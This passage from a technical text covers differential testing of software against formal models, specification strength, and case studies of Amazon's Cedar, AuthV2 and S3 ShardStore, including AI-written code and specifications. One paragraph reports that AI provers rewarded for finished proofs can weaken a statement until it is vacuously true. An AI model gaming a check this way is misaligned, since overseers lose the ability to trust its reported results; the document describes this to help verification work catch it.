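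Some students had made the same mistake. For instance, the specification asked them to compare angles, and several compared the cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics but not when the computer rounds its numbers. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, also found that different mistakes in different parts of the code led to failures on the same inputs, because some special inputs were difficult however a programmer approached the problem. They doubted that having the students use different programming languages would have helped much.

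The experiment started a long argument with other researchers, above all at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had been developing systems that run several versions at once and take a majority vote. They objected that student programs were poor evidence about professional ones, and that a stricter development process would have removed many of the shared faults before the final tests. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that they had not claimed multiple versions are useless, only that nobody may assume the versions fail independently. They were surely right on this narrower point, since an engineer who multiplies two small failure rates needs the assumption to be true, and a single counterexample shows that it can be badly false.

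The same data are more encouraging for differential testing. The published counts imply that when one version failed, another version picked at random failed on the same input about 2 per cent of the time, so comparing the two would have exposed the other 98 per cent of failures. One unusually poor version accounts for about half of all the failures, so the exact figure is only a rough guide. Still, a second version can be good at exposing bugs even when it falls far short of what a voting system needs.

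### Why a shared mistake is invisible

As before, *P* is the implementation and *M* the model. If the implementation is wrong on some input, then the model either gives a different answer, which the comparison reveals, or gives the same wrong answer, which it doesn't. So

*Pr(P is wrong) ≤ Pr(P ≠ M) + Pr(P = M and both are wrong)*

A clean run of *N* tests limits the rate at which the gate and its model disagree to about 3/*N*, but it does not limit the rate at which both make the same mistake. Suppose they share a mistake that affects one request in 10,000. After 10^8 clean tests, the tester knows that they disagree on fewer than 3 requests in 10^8, but the gate is wrong more than 3,000 times as often as that.

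A gate is an especially bad case for this kind of comparison because it has only two answers. If the gate and the model are both wrong about a request, they give the same answer and the comparison misses the error. Knight and Leveson's programs returned 241 yes-or-no values for each input, so two versions could both fail on an input and still give different outputs. This is a good reason to have the gate and the model also return the list of rules that matched, and to compare the lists, since two programs that both wrongly answer ALLOW may have matched different rules.

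Why should separate authors make mistakes on the same inputs? Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a simple explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let *θ(x)* be the probability that a randomly chosen author's program fails on the input *x*. Two authors who never communicate both fail on that input with probability *θ(x)²*. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

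*E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)*

The first term on the right is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of requests contain something awkward like `..`, each author gets an awkward request wrong with probability 0.1, and neither gets any other request wrong. Each program then fails on 1 request in 1,000. Multiplying the rates predicts a joint failure once in a million requests, but the true figure is once in 10,000. Even though the authors work independently, the comparison misses a tenth of each program's failures.

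A proof about the model gives some protection against shared mistakes because, by the earlier inequality, they can survive only in behaviour that no proved property covers. For example, if the model ignores `..`, an attempt to prove that it never allows a request for a file outside the permitted folders will fail, provided the property handles `..` correctly. If the property also treats a path as a plain list of names, the proof will succeed, and the code, the model and the property will all contain the same mistake.

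### When AI writes both the code and the model

A language model can easily write both the implementation and the formal model, but the two may then share most of their failures. Suppose an AI system's mistakes are consistent, so that on any given input its programs either nearly always fail or nearly never do. Then, in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the probability *θ(x)* that a version fails on input *x* is close to 1 or 0, *θ(x)²* is almost the same as *θ(x)*, and almost every failure is shared. Ten more versions from the same system would add very little. A version by a different AI system or a human should add more, but its author may have learned from the same textbooks and would be working from the same ambiguous instructions.

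How the model relates to the code also matters. Andrews and Zhang had Claude copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting proofs. They counted a function as finished once a second agent, which had not written it, had reviewed the work, and 4,071 functions have reached that stage. The tests make it likely that the copies are faithful, but a faithful copy reproduces any bugs in the original. If the C code gives a wrong answer for some large number, the Lean code gives the same wrong answer, so comparing the two does not reveal the bug.

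Yet the project led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang credit the proofs for these discoveries, because proving something about a function requires stating exactly what it does in every odd case, including cases that the Python manual does not mention. The comparison established that they were reasoning about the real program.

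The opposite error is a model that has too little to do with the code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude for a formal specification of part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers using an algorithm called Raft. Claude returned more or less the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, and it passed every check despite having little to do with etcd. In the same benchmark, specifications by leading language models scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for conformance to the code.

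Differential testing is good at catching errors of that second kind. If the model describes a textbook algorithm and the code does something else, their outputs will soon differ. Tolmach and Klaus recommend it for any model that can run, as a less laborious alternative to proving that the translation from code to model is correct. They add that fixing one bug in a mechanical translator fixes every similar bug in the models it produces, whereas correcting a language model's output fixes only that output.

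The safest second version is often one that already exists. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company replaced the Python software that customers use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in Rust in about a week. Teams of Claude agents then used the old Python version as the oracle and tracked down the differences. Because the two versions had different histories, a mistake in the new code was unlikely to match one in the old. Regehr had the same advantage when testing a C compiler written by an AI system. Regehr's random program generator, Csmith, relies on comparing compilers with one another, and good human-written compilers already exist.

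An old version is an unreliable standard for correct behaviour, though. A team replacing a live system may want to preserve its quirks because customers have come to depend on them, but it might not want to preserve those of a permission gate. If the old gate mishandled `..`, a test that requires identical behaviour will report the corrected gate as faulty, and an agent told to remove all differences may reintroduce the vulnerability.

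### Specifications that allow too much

A model that computes one answer can compute the wrong one, and a specification that only checks answers can also be too weak, accepting wrong answers along with right ones. Even a proof that software meets such a weak specification gives little protection.

IronFleet is a distributed system with a machine-checked proof, written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One part keeps several computers in step by having them carry out the same requests in the same order. A client resends its request when a reply gets lost, so the system has to recognise repeats and avoid acting on them twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues recount in *DafnyCert* (2026) that Fonseca and colleagues disabled the handling of duplicates with a small patch, and that the damaged program still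 passed verification.

This could be serious in a permission system. If a manager approves one payment by an AI agent and the system processes the approval twice, the agent can pay twice. An executable model would have had a good chance of catching the patch, because it must reach one definite state after each request, so its author would have had to decide what happens when a request is repeated. If the author decided correctly and the input generator sent some repeats, the patched program and the model would have reached different states.

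Silva and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. A specification has a precondition *P(x)*, which says which inputs are valid, and a postcondition *Q(x, y)*, which says whether *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. The outputs that it accepts for an input are

*A(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }*

The specification is strong if *A(x)* contains exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it contains more than one for some valid input. It is vacuous if there are no valid inputs, in which case every program satisfies it.

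The DafnyCert tool looks for evidence that anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is strong, it writes a small program that calls the method twice on equal inputs, and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny may use only the specification, not the method's code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows only one result for each input. To show that a specification is weak, the tool plants bugs by making many small changes to the method. It keeps the altered versions that still pass verification and runs them beside the original on generated inputs. If one gives a different output, the specification accepts two programs that behave differently.

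In one example, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. DafnyCert replaced the entire method with a line that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. The original method returns 462 for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1.

Silva and colleagues obtained such evidence for 3,910 verified methods from two existing benchmarks, 91 per cent of it automatically. Of these methods, 3,323 (85 per cent) had weak specifications. A high share is unsurprising because the benchmarks include weak specifications on purpose. The errors in the benchmarks' labels are more worrying. In one benchmark, VeriEquivBench, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files were weak. In the other, people who were looking for weak specifications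 had assigned the labels by hand. They got 20 of 218 labels wrong, and in 19 of those cases they had labelled a weak specification strong.

A strong specification can still be wrong. For example, a specification that requires a gate to answer DENY to every request allows exactly one output for each input, but it is useless. Some weak specifications are fine, like the earlier one for TCP, because several outputs are acceptable. Silva and colleagues leave out methods that can behave differently on the same input. DafnyCert gives a reviewer a concrete example of what the specification permits, and the reviewer can quickly see that 0 rungs is the wrong answer.

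Finding out whether a specification is right requires testing it against examples of right and wrong behaviour. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) did this for specifications written by language models. They asked each model to translate 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, from English into formal specifications. They then ran each specification to check that it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, and rejected invalid inputs and incorrect outputs.

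The paper's simplest example is finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification accepts any position where the number occurs. Another rejects sorted lists with repeated numbers, and a third cannot accept the answer "not found". Each looks plausible and fails on only one of the four kinds of case.

The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other leading models scored between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and the open models no more than 25.5 per cent. Models often could not write a correct specification for a problem even when they could write correct code for it. Newer models may well do better, but these scores also overstate the models' ability, because they fell steadily as the researchers added more tests, and more varied ones. The most useful additions were "hacks", inputs that human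 competitors had designed to break each other's programs, which exposed faults in the specifications that the site's official tests had missed.

A second language model asked to read the specification missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught, so it was a poor substitute for them. A team that has one AI system write the gate's model and another approve it should therefore also run the model on requests whose answers a person has worked out by hand, including requests designed to get past it.

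*Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a much better result on another benchmark, CLEVER. Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems, though only 81.3 per cent met the benchmark's own equivalence criterion. Different problems and different ways of judging could explain most of the gap between the two studies. Within this study alone, the way specifications were judged changed the result by 17.5 percentage points.

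An AI system that has to produce a finished proof may also have an incentive to get the specification wrong. Tolmach and Klaus point out that if training rewards a system for completing proofs, weakening the statement is an easier way to succeed than finding the bug. In their example, a language model had to formalise the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement is trivially true, or vacuous in Silva and colleagues' terms, and a checker would accept its proof.

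One remedy is to settle the specification before the proving starts. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) did this to prove security properties of the software behind the Signal messaging app. An agent under human guidance wrote the specifications, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The system accepted a proof only if Lean confirmed that it established the approved statement, so the agents could not make their job easier by changing the statement. People still had to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that no proof covered.

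## Cedar: daily random comparison of a Rust program with a Lean model

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Its developers, Disselkoen and colleagues, prove theorems about a small formal model of Cedar, then use random tests to check that the production program agrees with the model. They call this process verification-guided development.

A rule in Cedar is a policy. It permits or forbids an action on a resource by a principal, the person or program making the request. Two policies for a company's files might look like this:

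```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };

forbid (principal, action, resource in Folder::"keys");
```

The permit policy lets people read files they own. The forbid policy stops everyone from doing anything with files in the `keys` folder. When Alice asks to read a file, the application sends Cedar the request and the relevant facts, such as who owns the file and which folders contain it. Cedar's evaluator works out which policies match, and its authorizer combines the results into ALLOW or DENY. A separate validator checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them.

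### The model and its proofs

The team wrote the model in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof checker. The model of the authorizer is hardly longer than the `decide` function of the example gate. The team proved seven properties of the whole model:

- Forbid trumps permit: if any forbid policy matches, the answer is DENY.
- Default deny: if no permit policy matches, the answer is DENY.
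- Explicit allow: if the answer is ALLOW, some permit policy matched. (This is default deny stated the other way round.)
- Order independence: the order of the policies, and any duplicates among them, make no difference to the decision.
- Sound slicing: Cedar may pick out the policies relevant to a request and ignore the rest without changing the decision.
- Validation soundness: a policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as adding a number to a date.
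- Termination: every function in the model finishes.

The soundness of slicing matters because slicing is a useful optimisation in practice. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) found that it made authorization 10 to 18 times faster on average with one way of writing the policies.

AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* explains the short proof that forbid trumps permit. The proof assumes that a forbid policy matches the request. It then replaces the authorizer's name with its definition, which returns ALLOW only if the collection of matching forbid policies is empty. A helper theorem shows that this collection can't be empty if a forbid policy matches, so the answer is DENY. Because the model always follows this rule, the production program can break it only on requests where it disagrees with the model.

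However, the theorem covers only forbid policies that match. If evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy. Suppose a forbid policy applies when `resource.secret` is true, and somebody requests a file that has no `secret` attribute. The evaluation fails, so Cedar skips the forbid policy, and any matching permit policy lets the request through. The Lean model does the same, so a comparison would find no difference.

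The validator is meant to prevent such errors by checking each policy against a schema, which describes what kinds of things exist and what attributes they have. It would reject the `secret` policy unless the schema guaranteed the attribute or the policy first checked for it. Validation soundness is therefore an important security property. It was also the hardest to prove, taking 18 person-days.

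| Component | Lean model (lines) | Lean proofs (lines) | Production Rust (lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

The parser, which turns a policy's text into a data structure, has no model and makes up about a quarter of the production code in the table. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Lean had no library for generating parsers and it was unclear what they could prove about a parser.

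The proofs also rely on Lean's checker, which can have bugs, as the bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists the results of running 36 proof checkers on the Cedar proofs. 23 of them, including the official one, accepted the proofs, and some of the others crashed or ran out of time. The 23 acceptances give some reassurance because, although several of those checkers are variants of one another, a false theorem would still have to get past quite a few separately written programs.

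### Why the team did not prove the production code

Lean can compile programs to C, so the team could have written a fast, full-featured Cedar in Lean, proved it equivalent to the simple model, and deployed that. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against this because few programmers know Lean and it lacks many of the libraries that production software needs. An engineer investigating a failure might also have to step through the generated C and work out which Lean code it came from. And because C doesn't protect against memory errors, a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

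Cedar's developers could instead have proved the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 they judged that the tools for this were not ready. The tools couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library, accepted only certain styles of code and sometimes struggled with large programs. The developers would probably have had to rewrite code in an unnatural style for each release to keep the proofs working.

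This second set of reasons has weakened. Claude has since used Verus, one of the tools they mention, to prove the Python interpreter described earlier, which is also written in Rust. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, recommends Verus and Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, for proving Rust code. A proof of the Rust would still need a specification that people can read and check, and the Lean model would be a good one, so the team would lose little of its earlier work by adding such a proof now.

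### How the test inputs are made

A test of Cedar needs policies, a set of facts and a request. Generating them independently works as badly as it did for the example gate. The policies then refer to files that don't exist and compare numbers with users, so most tests only run the error-handling code.

The team's main generator therefore starts by inventing a schema, which might have users and files and give every file an owner. It then creates entities that fit the schema, such as Alice and a file she owns, and finally writes a policy and a request that use them. A policy that checks whether the requester owns the file now has a good chance of reaching the evaluator's main logic.

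Policies built this way rarely cause errors, so they leave the error handling largely untested. The team therefore wrote a second generator that uses names from the schema but can produce badly typed conditions, such as asking whether one user is less than another. They use both generators because the first produced more complicated inputs and found bugs faster. They had hoped that their testing tool, cargo-fuzz, which favours inputs that reach new code, would steer the second generator towards well-typed conditions as well and make the first unnecessary.

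These two generators each make one policy per test. A third makes several policies without conditions, to test how the authorizer combines them. It had found no bugs by 2024, which is unsurprising because the logic for combining policies takes only a few lines. None of the three authorizer tests that Disselkoen and colleagues describe used several policies with conditions at once, so those tests would have missed any bug that appears only when such policies are combined.

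Full line coverage was misleading because the tests could run every line even though many inputs exercised only error handling. Of the conditions from the schema-based generator, 35.5 per cent were just `true` or `false`, which test almost nothing about the evaluator. The team added a generator that produces expressions of every type, including numbers, strings and sets, and only 9.7 per cent of its Boolean expressions were bare `true` or `false`. Many of the rest contained strings, for example in comparisons, and so tested how Cedar handles special characters, which is easy to get wrong. Line coverage can miss such mistakes because comparing two one-letter strings runs the same line as comparing strings that include a backslash, even though the first test can't reveal a mistake in handling backslashes.

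The Lean model is fast enough that it doesn't slow down the tests. It takes a median of 6 microseconds per input, compared with 10 for the Rust program, which does more work.

Cedar's tests don't quite meet the assumptions behind the 3/N limit, because cargo-fuzz makes many of its inputs by changing earlier ones, and the generators are designed to reach difficult code rather than to imitate customer use. The limit is therefore only a rough guide to how often Cedar goes wrong in production.

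### What each method found

The team found 4 bugs while attempting proofs, all in the validator. They found 10 more by comparing the Rust program with the model, and another 11 through property-based tests of the Rust program. These numbers probably depend on what counts as a separate bug, because *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports 25 bugs from differential testing. That figure dates from when the model was still written in the language Dafny.

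Of the 10 disagreements listed, two are described as errors in the Rust program and one as an error in the model. The other seven are described only as differences. Two of those seven were as minor as a function being named `lt` in one version and `lessThan` in the other.

Four of the ten involved IP addresses, which policies use to restrict where requests may come from. In one, the mistake was in the model, which rejected `::`, a valid IPv6 address. In another, the Rust program accepted octal numbers in addresses and the model did not. Many programs treat a number with a leading zero as octal and read `010.0.0.1` as 8.0.0.1, while others read it as 10.0.0.1. If Cedar read such an address differently from the rest of a company's software, a policy meant for one machine could apply to another. The comparison also exposed a bug in an outside package that Cedar used to parse IP addresses, and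 the team eventually wrote its own parser.

Sometimes the two programs disagreed but neither was wrong. An early, unreleased version of Cedar had a function for the length of a string, which could reasonably mean the number of bytes, code points (the units of the Unicode standard) or characters a reader sees. The letter é, typed as an *e* followed by a separate accent, is one visible character, two code points and three bytes. The language's design left the choice open, and random tests exposed this flaw because the model's author and the Rust program's author had chosen differently. The team agreed that the function would confuse users and removed it.

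Round-trip tests found 8 of the 11 bugs that property tests caught. A round-trip test turns a policy into text, parses the text and checks that the result is the original policy. These tests showed the team that Cedar sometimes left out necessary parentheses around negations, and that its formatter could delete comments. Round trips need no model, so they suit the parser well, but they can't detect a mistake that the printer and the parser both make.

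The team found the other three by testing validation soundness on the Rust program. They ran policies that the validator had accepted and looked for type errors. They found all three before finishing the soundness proof, which supports the earlier advice to test before attempting a proof.

### Nine bugs that the tests missed

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their tests missed, with a cause for each.

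| Cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The generators never produced an input that triggered the bug, or almost never could | Wrong results from the `in` operation; an invalid decimal number accepted; a validator that never finished on certain inputs |
| The generators did not systematically produce malformed inputs | A parser crash; malformed policies accepted; a schema with unknown attributes accepted |
| No test called the interface | A crash when filling in a policy template; valid policies that could not be converted to JSON; faulty type-checking of policies made from templates |

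The bug in the `in` operator is the most worrying of these. Policies use `in` to decide whether a user belongs to a group or a file to a folder, as the forbid policy for `keys` does. This part of Cedar had a model and a daily comparison, but the tests still missed the bug because none contained the combination of facts that triggers it.

The generators never produced these malformed inputs because they build policies as data structures, and converting a data structure to text always gives correct syntax. The team also fed random bytes to the parser, but this had found nothing by 2024, much as random characters had achieved little in McKeeman's compiler tests.

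Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that its calls eventually stop, usually because something gets smaller with each call. For example, a function that climbs from a folder to its parent will stop only if no folder is its own ancestor. While writing the termination proof for the validator, the team discovered inputs on which it would run forever. Disselkoen and colleagues considered it extremely unlikely that random generation would produce such an input.

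### Releases and new features

In 2024 the team ran each kind of test for six hours a day. Käldström (2026) reports in *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* that the tests now run for about 12 hours a night. Pant puts the number of comparisons at about 100 million. The team releases a version of Cedar only after the comparisons and property tests pass. A new feature stays experimental until it has a Lean model and both kinds of test.

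Keeping the model up to date takes work. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that when the team added dates and durations to Cedar, extending the model and its proofs took 950 lines and about 26 person-days, including time spent resolving ambiguities in the written proposal for the feature.

The team also saves a reduced set of the generated inputs and runs them as ordinary tests whenever someone changes the code. These tests caught mistakes in early versions of wildcard matching before the nightly run could. Käldström says the collection now has millions of cases and made it feasible to rewrite the entire authorizer in Go.

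### Checking the policies themselves

If a policy is wrong, a correct authorizer will still apply it. To help catch such mistakes, the team built a symbolic compiler, which translates policies into logical formulas. A program called an SMT solver then searches for a request that makes a formula true. For example, a formula can describe a request that one set of policies allows and another denies. If the solver proves that no such request exists, then the second set allows every request that the first allows.

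AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. One policy lets people view photos they own and any public image file. A developer splits it into three policies, which permit owners to view their photos, permit everyone to view image files, and forbid viewing private files. The analysis reports that the new version is more restrictive, though it looks equivalent. A forbid policy overrides any permit policy, so owners can no longer view their own private photos. A few hand-written tests could easily have missed this.

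The symbolic compiler must translate every policy correctly, or its answers are worthless. Torlak models it in Lean and proves it correct by splitting the problem in two. Take the condition `resource.level == "100"`, where the level is unknown. The compiler produces the formula *L = "100"*. Filling in *L = "200"* makes the formula false, which is also what the ordinary evaluator returns for a resource with level 200. In general, let *e* be an expression, *s* an input with unknowns in it and *I* a choice of values for the unknowns. Torlak proves that it doesn't matter whether the values go in before or after compiling:

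*fill(compile(e, s), I) = compile(e, fill(s, I))*

Torlak also proves that when an input *t* has no unknowns left, the compiler gives the evaluator's answer:

*compile(e, t) = evaluate(e, t)*

Putting *fill(s, I)* in place of *t* and joining the two equations gives the result the team needs:

*fill(compile(e, s), I) = evaluate(e, fill(s, I))*

An earlier attempt to prove this last equation directly in Dafny took about 8,000 lines, covered only part of Cedar, and was hard to maintain. In Lean, the final step takes four lines, but the full set of proofs is 21,747 lines long and took 505 hours, compared with 158 hours for the models. The proofs revealed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplified formulas and handled errors.

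The team then rewrote the symbolic compiler in Rust for a production service, and the Lean version is now the oracle in daily random tests of that service. No such proof covers the SMT solver. If it wrongly reported that no request satisfied a formula, the analysis would classify a dangerous policy change as safe.

### Later bugs and security advisories

Some bugs in the modelled parts of Cedar have reached releases despite the release rule. The notes in GitHub's *Update Rust crate cedar-policy-core to v4.10.0* (2025) include a fix for reading small negative decimal numbers, which the team applied to four series of releases, from 4.5 to 4.8. If the team followed the release rule, versions with this bug had passed the nightly tests, so either the generators rarely produced such numbers or the model shared the mistake. Version 4.8.0 also made the Rust validator slightly more permissive to match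 the Lean model, so the two had disagreed in earlier releases.

Four security advisories from 2026 concern the software that connects Cedar to applications. Each has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

Cedar's Java library sends requests to the Rust engine as JSON, where the key `__entity` marks a reference to an entity such as a user or file. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) explains that the library did not stop applications from using that key in ordinary data. An attacker who could choose the keys in that data, for instance through request headers, could make the engine treat a plain record as an entity reference. The flaw mattered only if a policy used the value in a condition.

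The same library could turn values into policy text without escaping quotation marks. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) warns that if an application built policies from users' input this way, an attacker could add `|| true` to a permit policy's condition so that it always held, or `&& false` to a forbid policy's condition so that it never held. The theorem that forbid trumps permit would still be true, because the altered forbid policy would no longer match anything. Cedar's documentation advises developers to use templates rather than join pieces of policy text, but one of Cedar's own libraries offered an unsafe way to build policies from text.

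A less serious mistake in the Java library reversed part of an equality check, so an identifier did not equal itself. PT Security's *PT-2026-57856* (2026) notes that this could affect applications that used the check in their own decisions, but did not affect Cedar's decisions, which the Rust engine makes.

The last advisory concerns an add-on for Express, a web server framework. The add-on uses the address of each web request to determine which Cedar action to check. According to GitLab (2026), it used the whole address, including the query string after the question mark, while Express used only the path to determine which code to run. A user could therefore bypass the authorization check by changing the query string (OSV, *CVE-2026-49473*, 2026).

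The nightly comparison could not have found this bug, however long it ran. The add-on converts a web request *r* into a Cedar request *t(r)*, so the decision in production is *P(t(r))*. The tests compare *P(x)* with *M(x)* on requests *x* that are already in Cedar's form, so they never run *t*. If *t* specifies the wrong action, the engine and the model will both return the correct decision for that action, and the comparison will find no difference. To catch the mistake, a tester would have to start from raw web addresses, including odd query strings, and compare the action that Cedar checks with the code that Express runs.

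## Amazon's authorization engine and S3: comparison on production traffic and changing state

Cedar's nightly tests use generated requests. When Amazon replaced the engine that controls access to its cloud services, it could also test with real requests, because more than 200 services were already calling that engine about a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes the four-year replacement of AuthV1, the old engine, with AuthV2.

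Both engines work much like the example gate. A customer's policies allow or deny actions on resources, sometimes under a condition such as a date or a file name pattern, and a matching deny overrides any allow. After AuthV1 had been in use for about a decade, its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change to its Java code would not disrupt some customer. They wanted an engine they could change safely that behaved exactly like the old one.

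### Recovering a specification from old code

AuthV1's documentation described its behaviour only semi-formally, so the team also read the Java code and wrote the behaviour down as a simple executable program, which they could test against AuthV1 before building anything else. These tests needed a compiler from the Dafny language to Java, which did not exist in early 2020, so the team first wrote a temporary version in Scala. The Scala version took about two months to write and was about 1,100 lines long.

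One part of the specification decides whether a text matches a pattern such as `photo-*.jpg`, where `*` stands for any run of characters. When it reaches a star, it tries both ending the star's match there and extending it by one character. That rule is easy to check by eye, but the number of possibilities can grow exponentially. The production version takes at most quadratic time, but it is 220 lines long, and half of them are only for the proof.

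The team then compared the specification with AuthV1 on random policies and requests. As with the example gate, they had to write generators by hand to make matches likely. After about three person-months, the tests ran 83 per cent of the instructions and 72 per cent of the branches. They had exposed 13 differences, and the team corrected the specification each time. The team was using the old implementation to check the model, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

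They also proved 52 lemmas about the specification, including that a matching deny always overrides an allow and that two stars in a row mean the same as one. A failed proof would have pointed to a mistake in the specification or unexpected behaviour in AuthV1.

### From the proof to Java code

Existing tools for proving Java programs correct handled poorly some features that AuthV1 relied on, such as exceptions and data that changes in place, so the team wrote the new engine in Dafny. Each production method has a proof that it returns the same value as the matching function in the specification, on every input. The engine is 2,751 lines long, and the specification and proofs are 11,570.

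Amazon needed Java in production, but the Java that Dafny's compiler produced at the time was slow and hard to read. The team wrote a second compiler that translates a subset of Dafny almost line by line, so that the engineers who ran AuthV1 could review the Java without learning Dafny.

Nobody proved this compiler correct, but the team tested it against the standard compiler on randomly generated programs and fixed several bugs. The proof also relies on about 1,500 lines that describe how Java's own library behaves, which Dafny accepts as true. If one of those descriptions were wrong, the Java code could give a wrong answer even though the proof succeeded. Comparing the finished Java with AuthV1 was therefore sensible even after the proof.

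The proofs were hard to maintain. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, often for no apparent reason, and the repairs delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the most fragile proofs to rely less on automation, which cut the number of fragile proof steps from 41 to 4.

### Shadow testing on live requests

In shadow testing, a candidate system runs beside the live one on real traffic, but its answers are used only for comparison. AuthV1 continued to make every decision while AuthV2 processed the same requests. The team began in 2023 with 0.1 per cent of decisions and raised the share to 100 per cent as differences became rarer.

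| Comparison with AuthV1 | Inputs | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Early specification | Random policies and requests | 13 |
| Eight successive versions of AuthV2 | Production requests during 2023 | 7 |
| Last of those versions | 10^15 production requests | 0 |
| AuthV2 live, AuthV1 as the shadow | One month of production after launch | 0 |

All seven differences on live traffic arose because the specification had missed some detail of AuthV1's behaviour, not because of errors in the proofs or tools. The 13 earlier differences also concerned the specification, since the production version of AuthV2 did not exist yet. One would hope for this result after proving that the code matches its specification, but it doesn't show how many coding mistakes the proof prevented, because nobody built an unproved AuthV2 for comparison. Cedar's developers, who test their Rust code against the model without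 proving it, did find errors in the code.

Chakarov and colleagues explain one of the seven differences in detail. AuthV1 kept milliseconds, but the team had left them out of the specification to make it and the proofs simpler. They reasoned that nobody needed such precision, because a policy change can take seconds to reach all of Amazon's systems.

Suppose a policy allows access up to and including 12:00:00, and a request arrives at 12:00:00.700. AuthV1 compares the full times and denies the request for being 0.7 seconds late. AuthV2 drops the milliseconds, finds the two times equal and allows it. The proof could not reveal this difference because the specification also dropped the milliseconds.

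Random tests could easily miss this difference. A generator that picks both times independently within one year puts them in the same second about once in 32 million tests, and one that produces only whole seconds can never expose the difference. Choosing request times close to the policy's limit would work better, but someone has to think of doing that. Live traffic can expose the difference without anyone anticipating it. If a service receives a thousand requests a second under such a policy, nearly all of those that arrive in the first second after noon will produce a disagreement.

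### What live traffic leaves out

The 10^15 agreements are evidence about ordinary use, but only weak evidence about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Production traffic probably includes many attempted break-ins, but only of kinds attackers already know.

The proof fills part of this gap. If the proof is sound, a new attack on AuthV2's decisions would have to exploit a mistake in the specification, the compiler, the assumptions about Java's library or something else in the trusted computing base.

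Comparing the engines on live traffic also can't expose errors they share. The team wrote the specification from AuthV1's code and changed it whenever it differed from the code, so any unrecognised mistake in AuthV1 is now also in AuthV2. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) calls behaviour "broken-as-usual" if it violates a product's original definition but has become part of the product over time. The 52 lemmas rule out only mistakes that would break a property they state.

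Even with a proof, testing and validation took about a third of the project's effort. Authorization is easy to shadow because deciding a request changes nothing, so both engines can safely do it. A storage system is harder because its answer depends on everything that earlier requests stored or deleted, and a test that controls only the current request can't reach most of its behaviour. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* reports that several quite different methods of generating inputs all stopped at similar levels of code coverage, apparently because the remaining branches depended on state outside the inputs.

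### ShardStore: testing sequences of operations

Amazon S3 stores files, which it calls objects, for other companies' software. ShardStore is the program that keeps pieces of those objects on S3's hard disks. In *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021), Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues explain how they tested ShardStore against small reference models while other engineers were still writing it.

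ShardStore has about 44,000 lines of Rust, and the models have 450. The part that records where each piece of data lies on disk uses an elaborate tree structure, for instance, and its model is an ordinary in-memory table. A test is a random sequence of operations, which the tester runs on both:

```
Put(a, 3)     model: a = 3
Put(b, 7)     model: a = 3, b = 7
Reclaim       model: no change
Reboot        model: no change
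Get(a)        both must return 3
```

`Reclaim` moves data on disk to free space left by deleted items. It does nothing in the model, so running it tests whether cleanup changes what a customer can read, which it never should. After each operation, the test also checks that ShardStore and the model hold the same data.

The team made the generator favour keys from earlier `Put` operations, so that `Get` would often find something, and sizes close to that of a disk page, where bugs are common. They also tried copying the object sizes and the ratio of reads to writes from production, but this had no effect. This result is compatible with the success of shadow testing on AuthV2, because AuthV2 received the actual policies and requests, with all their odd details, whereas ShardStore's generator received only some overall statistics.

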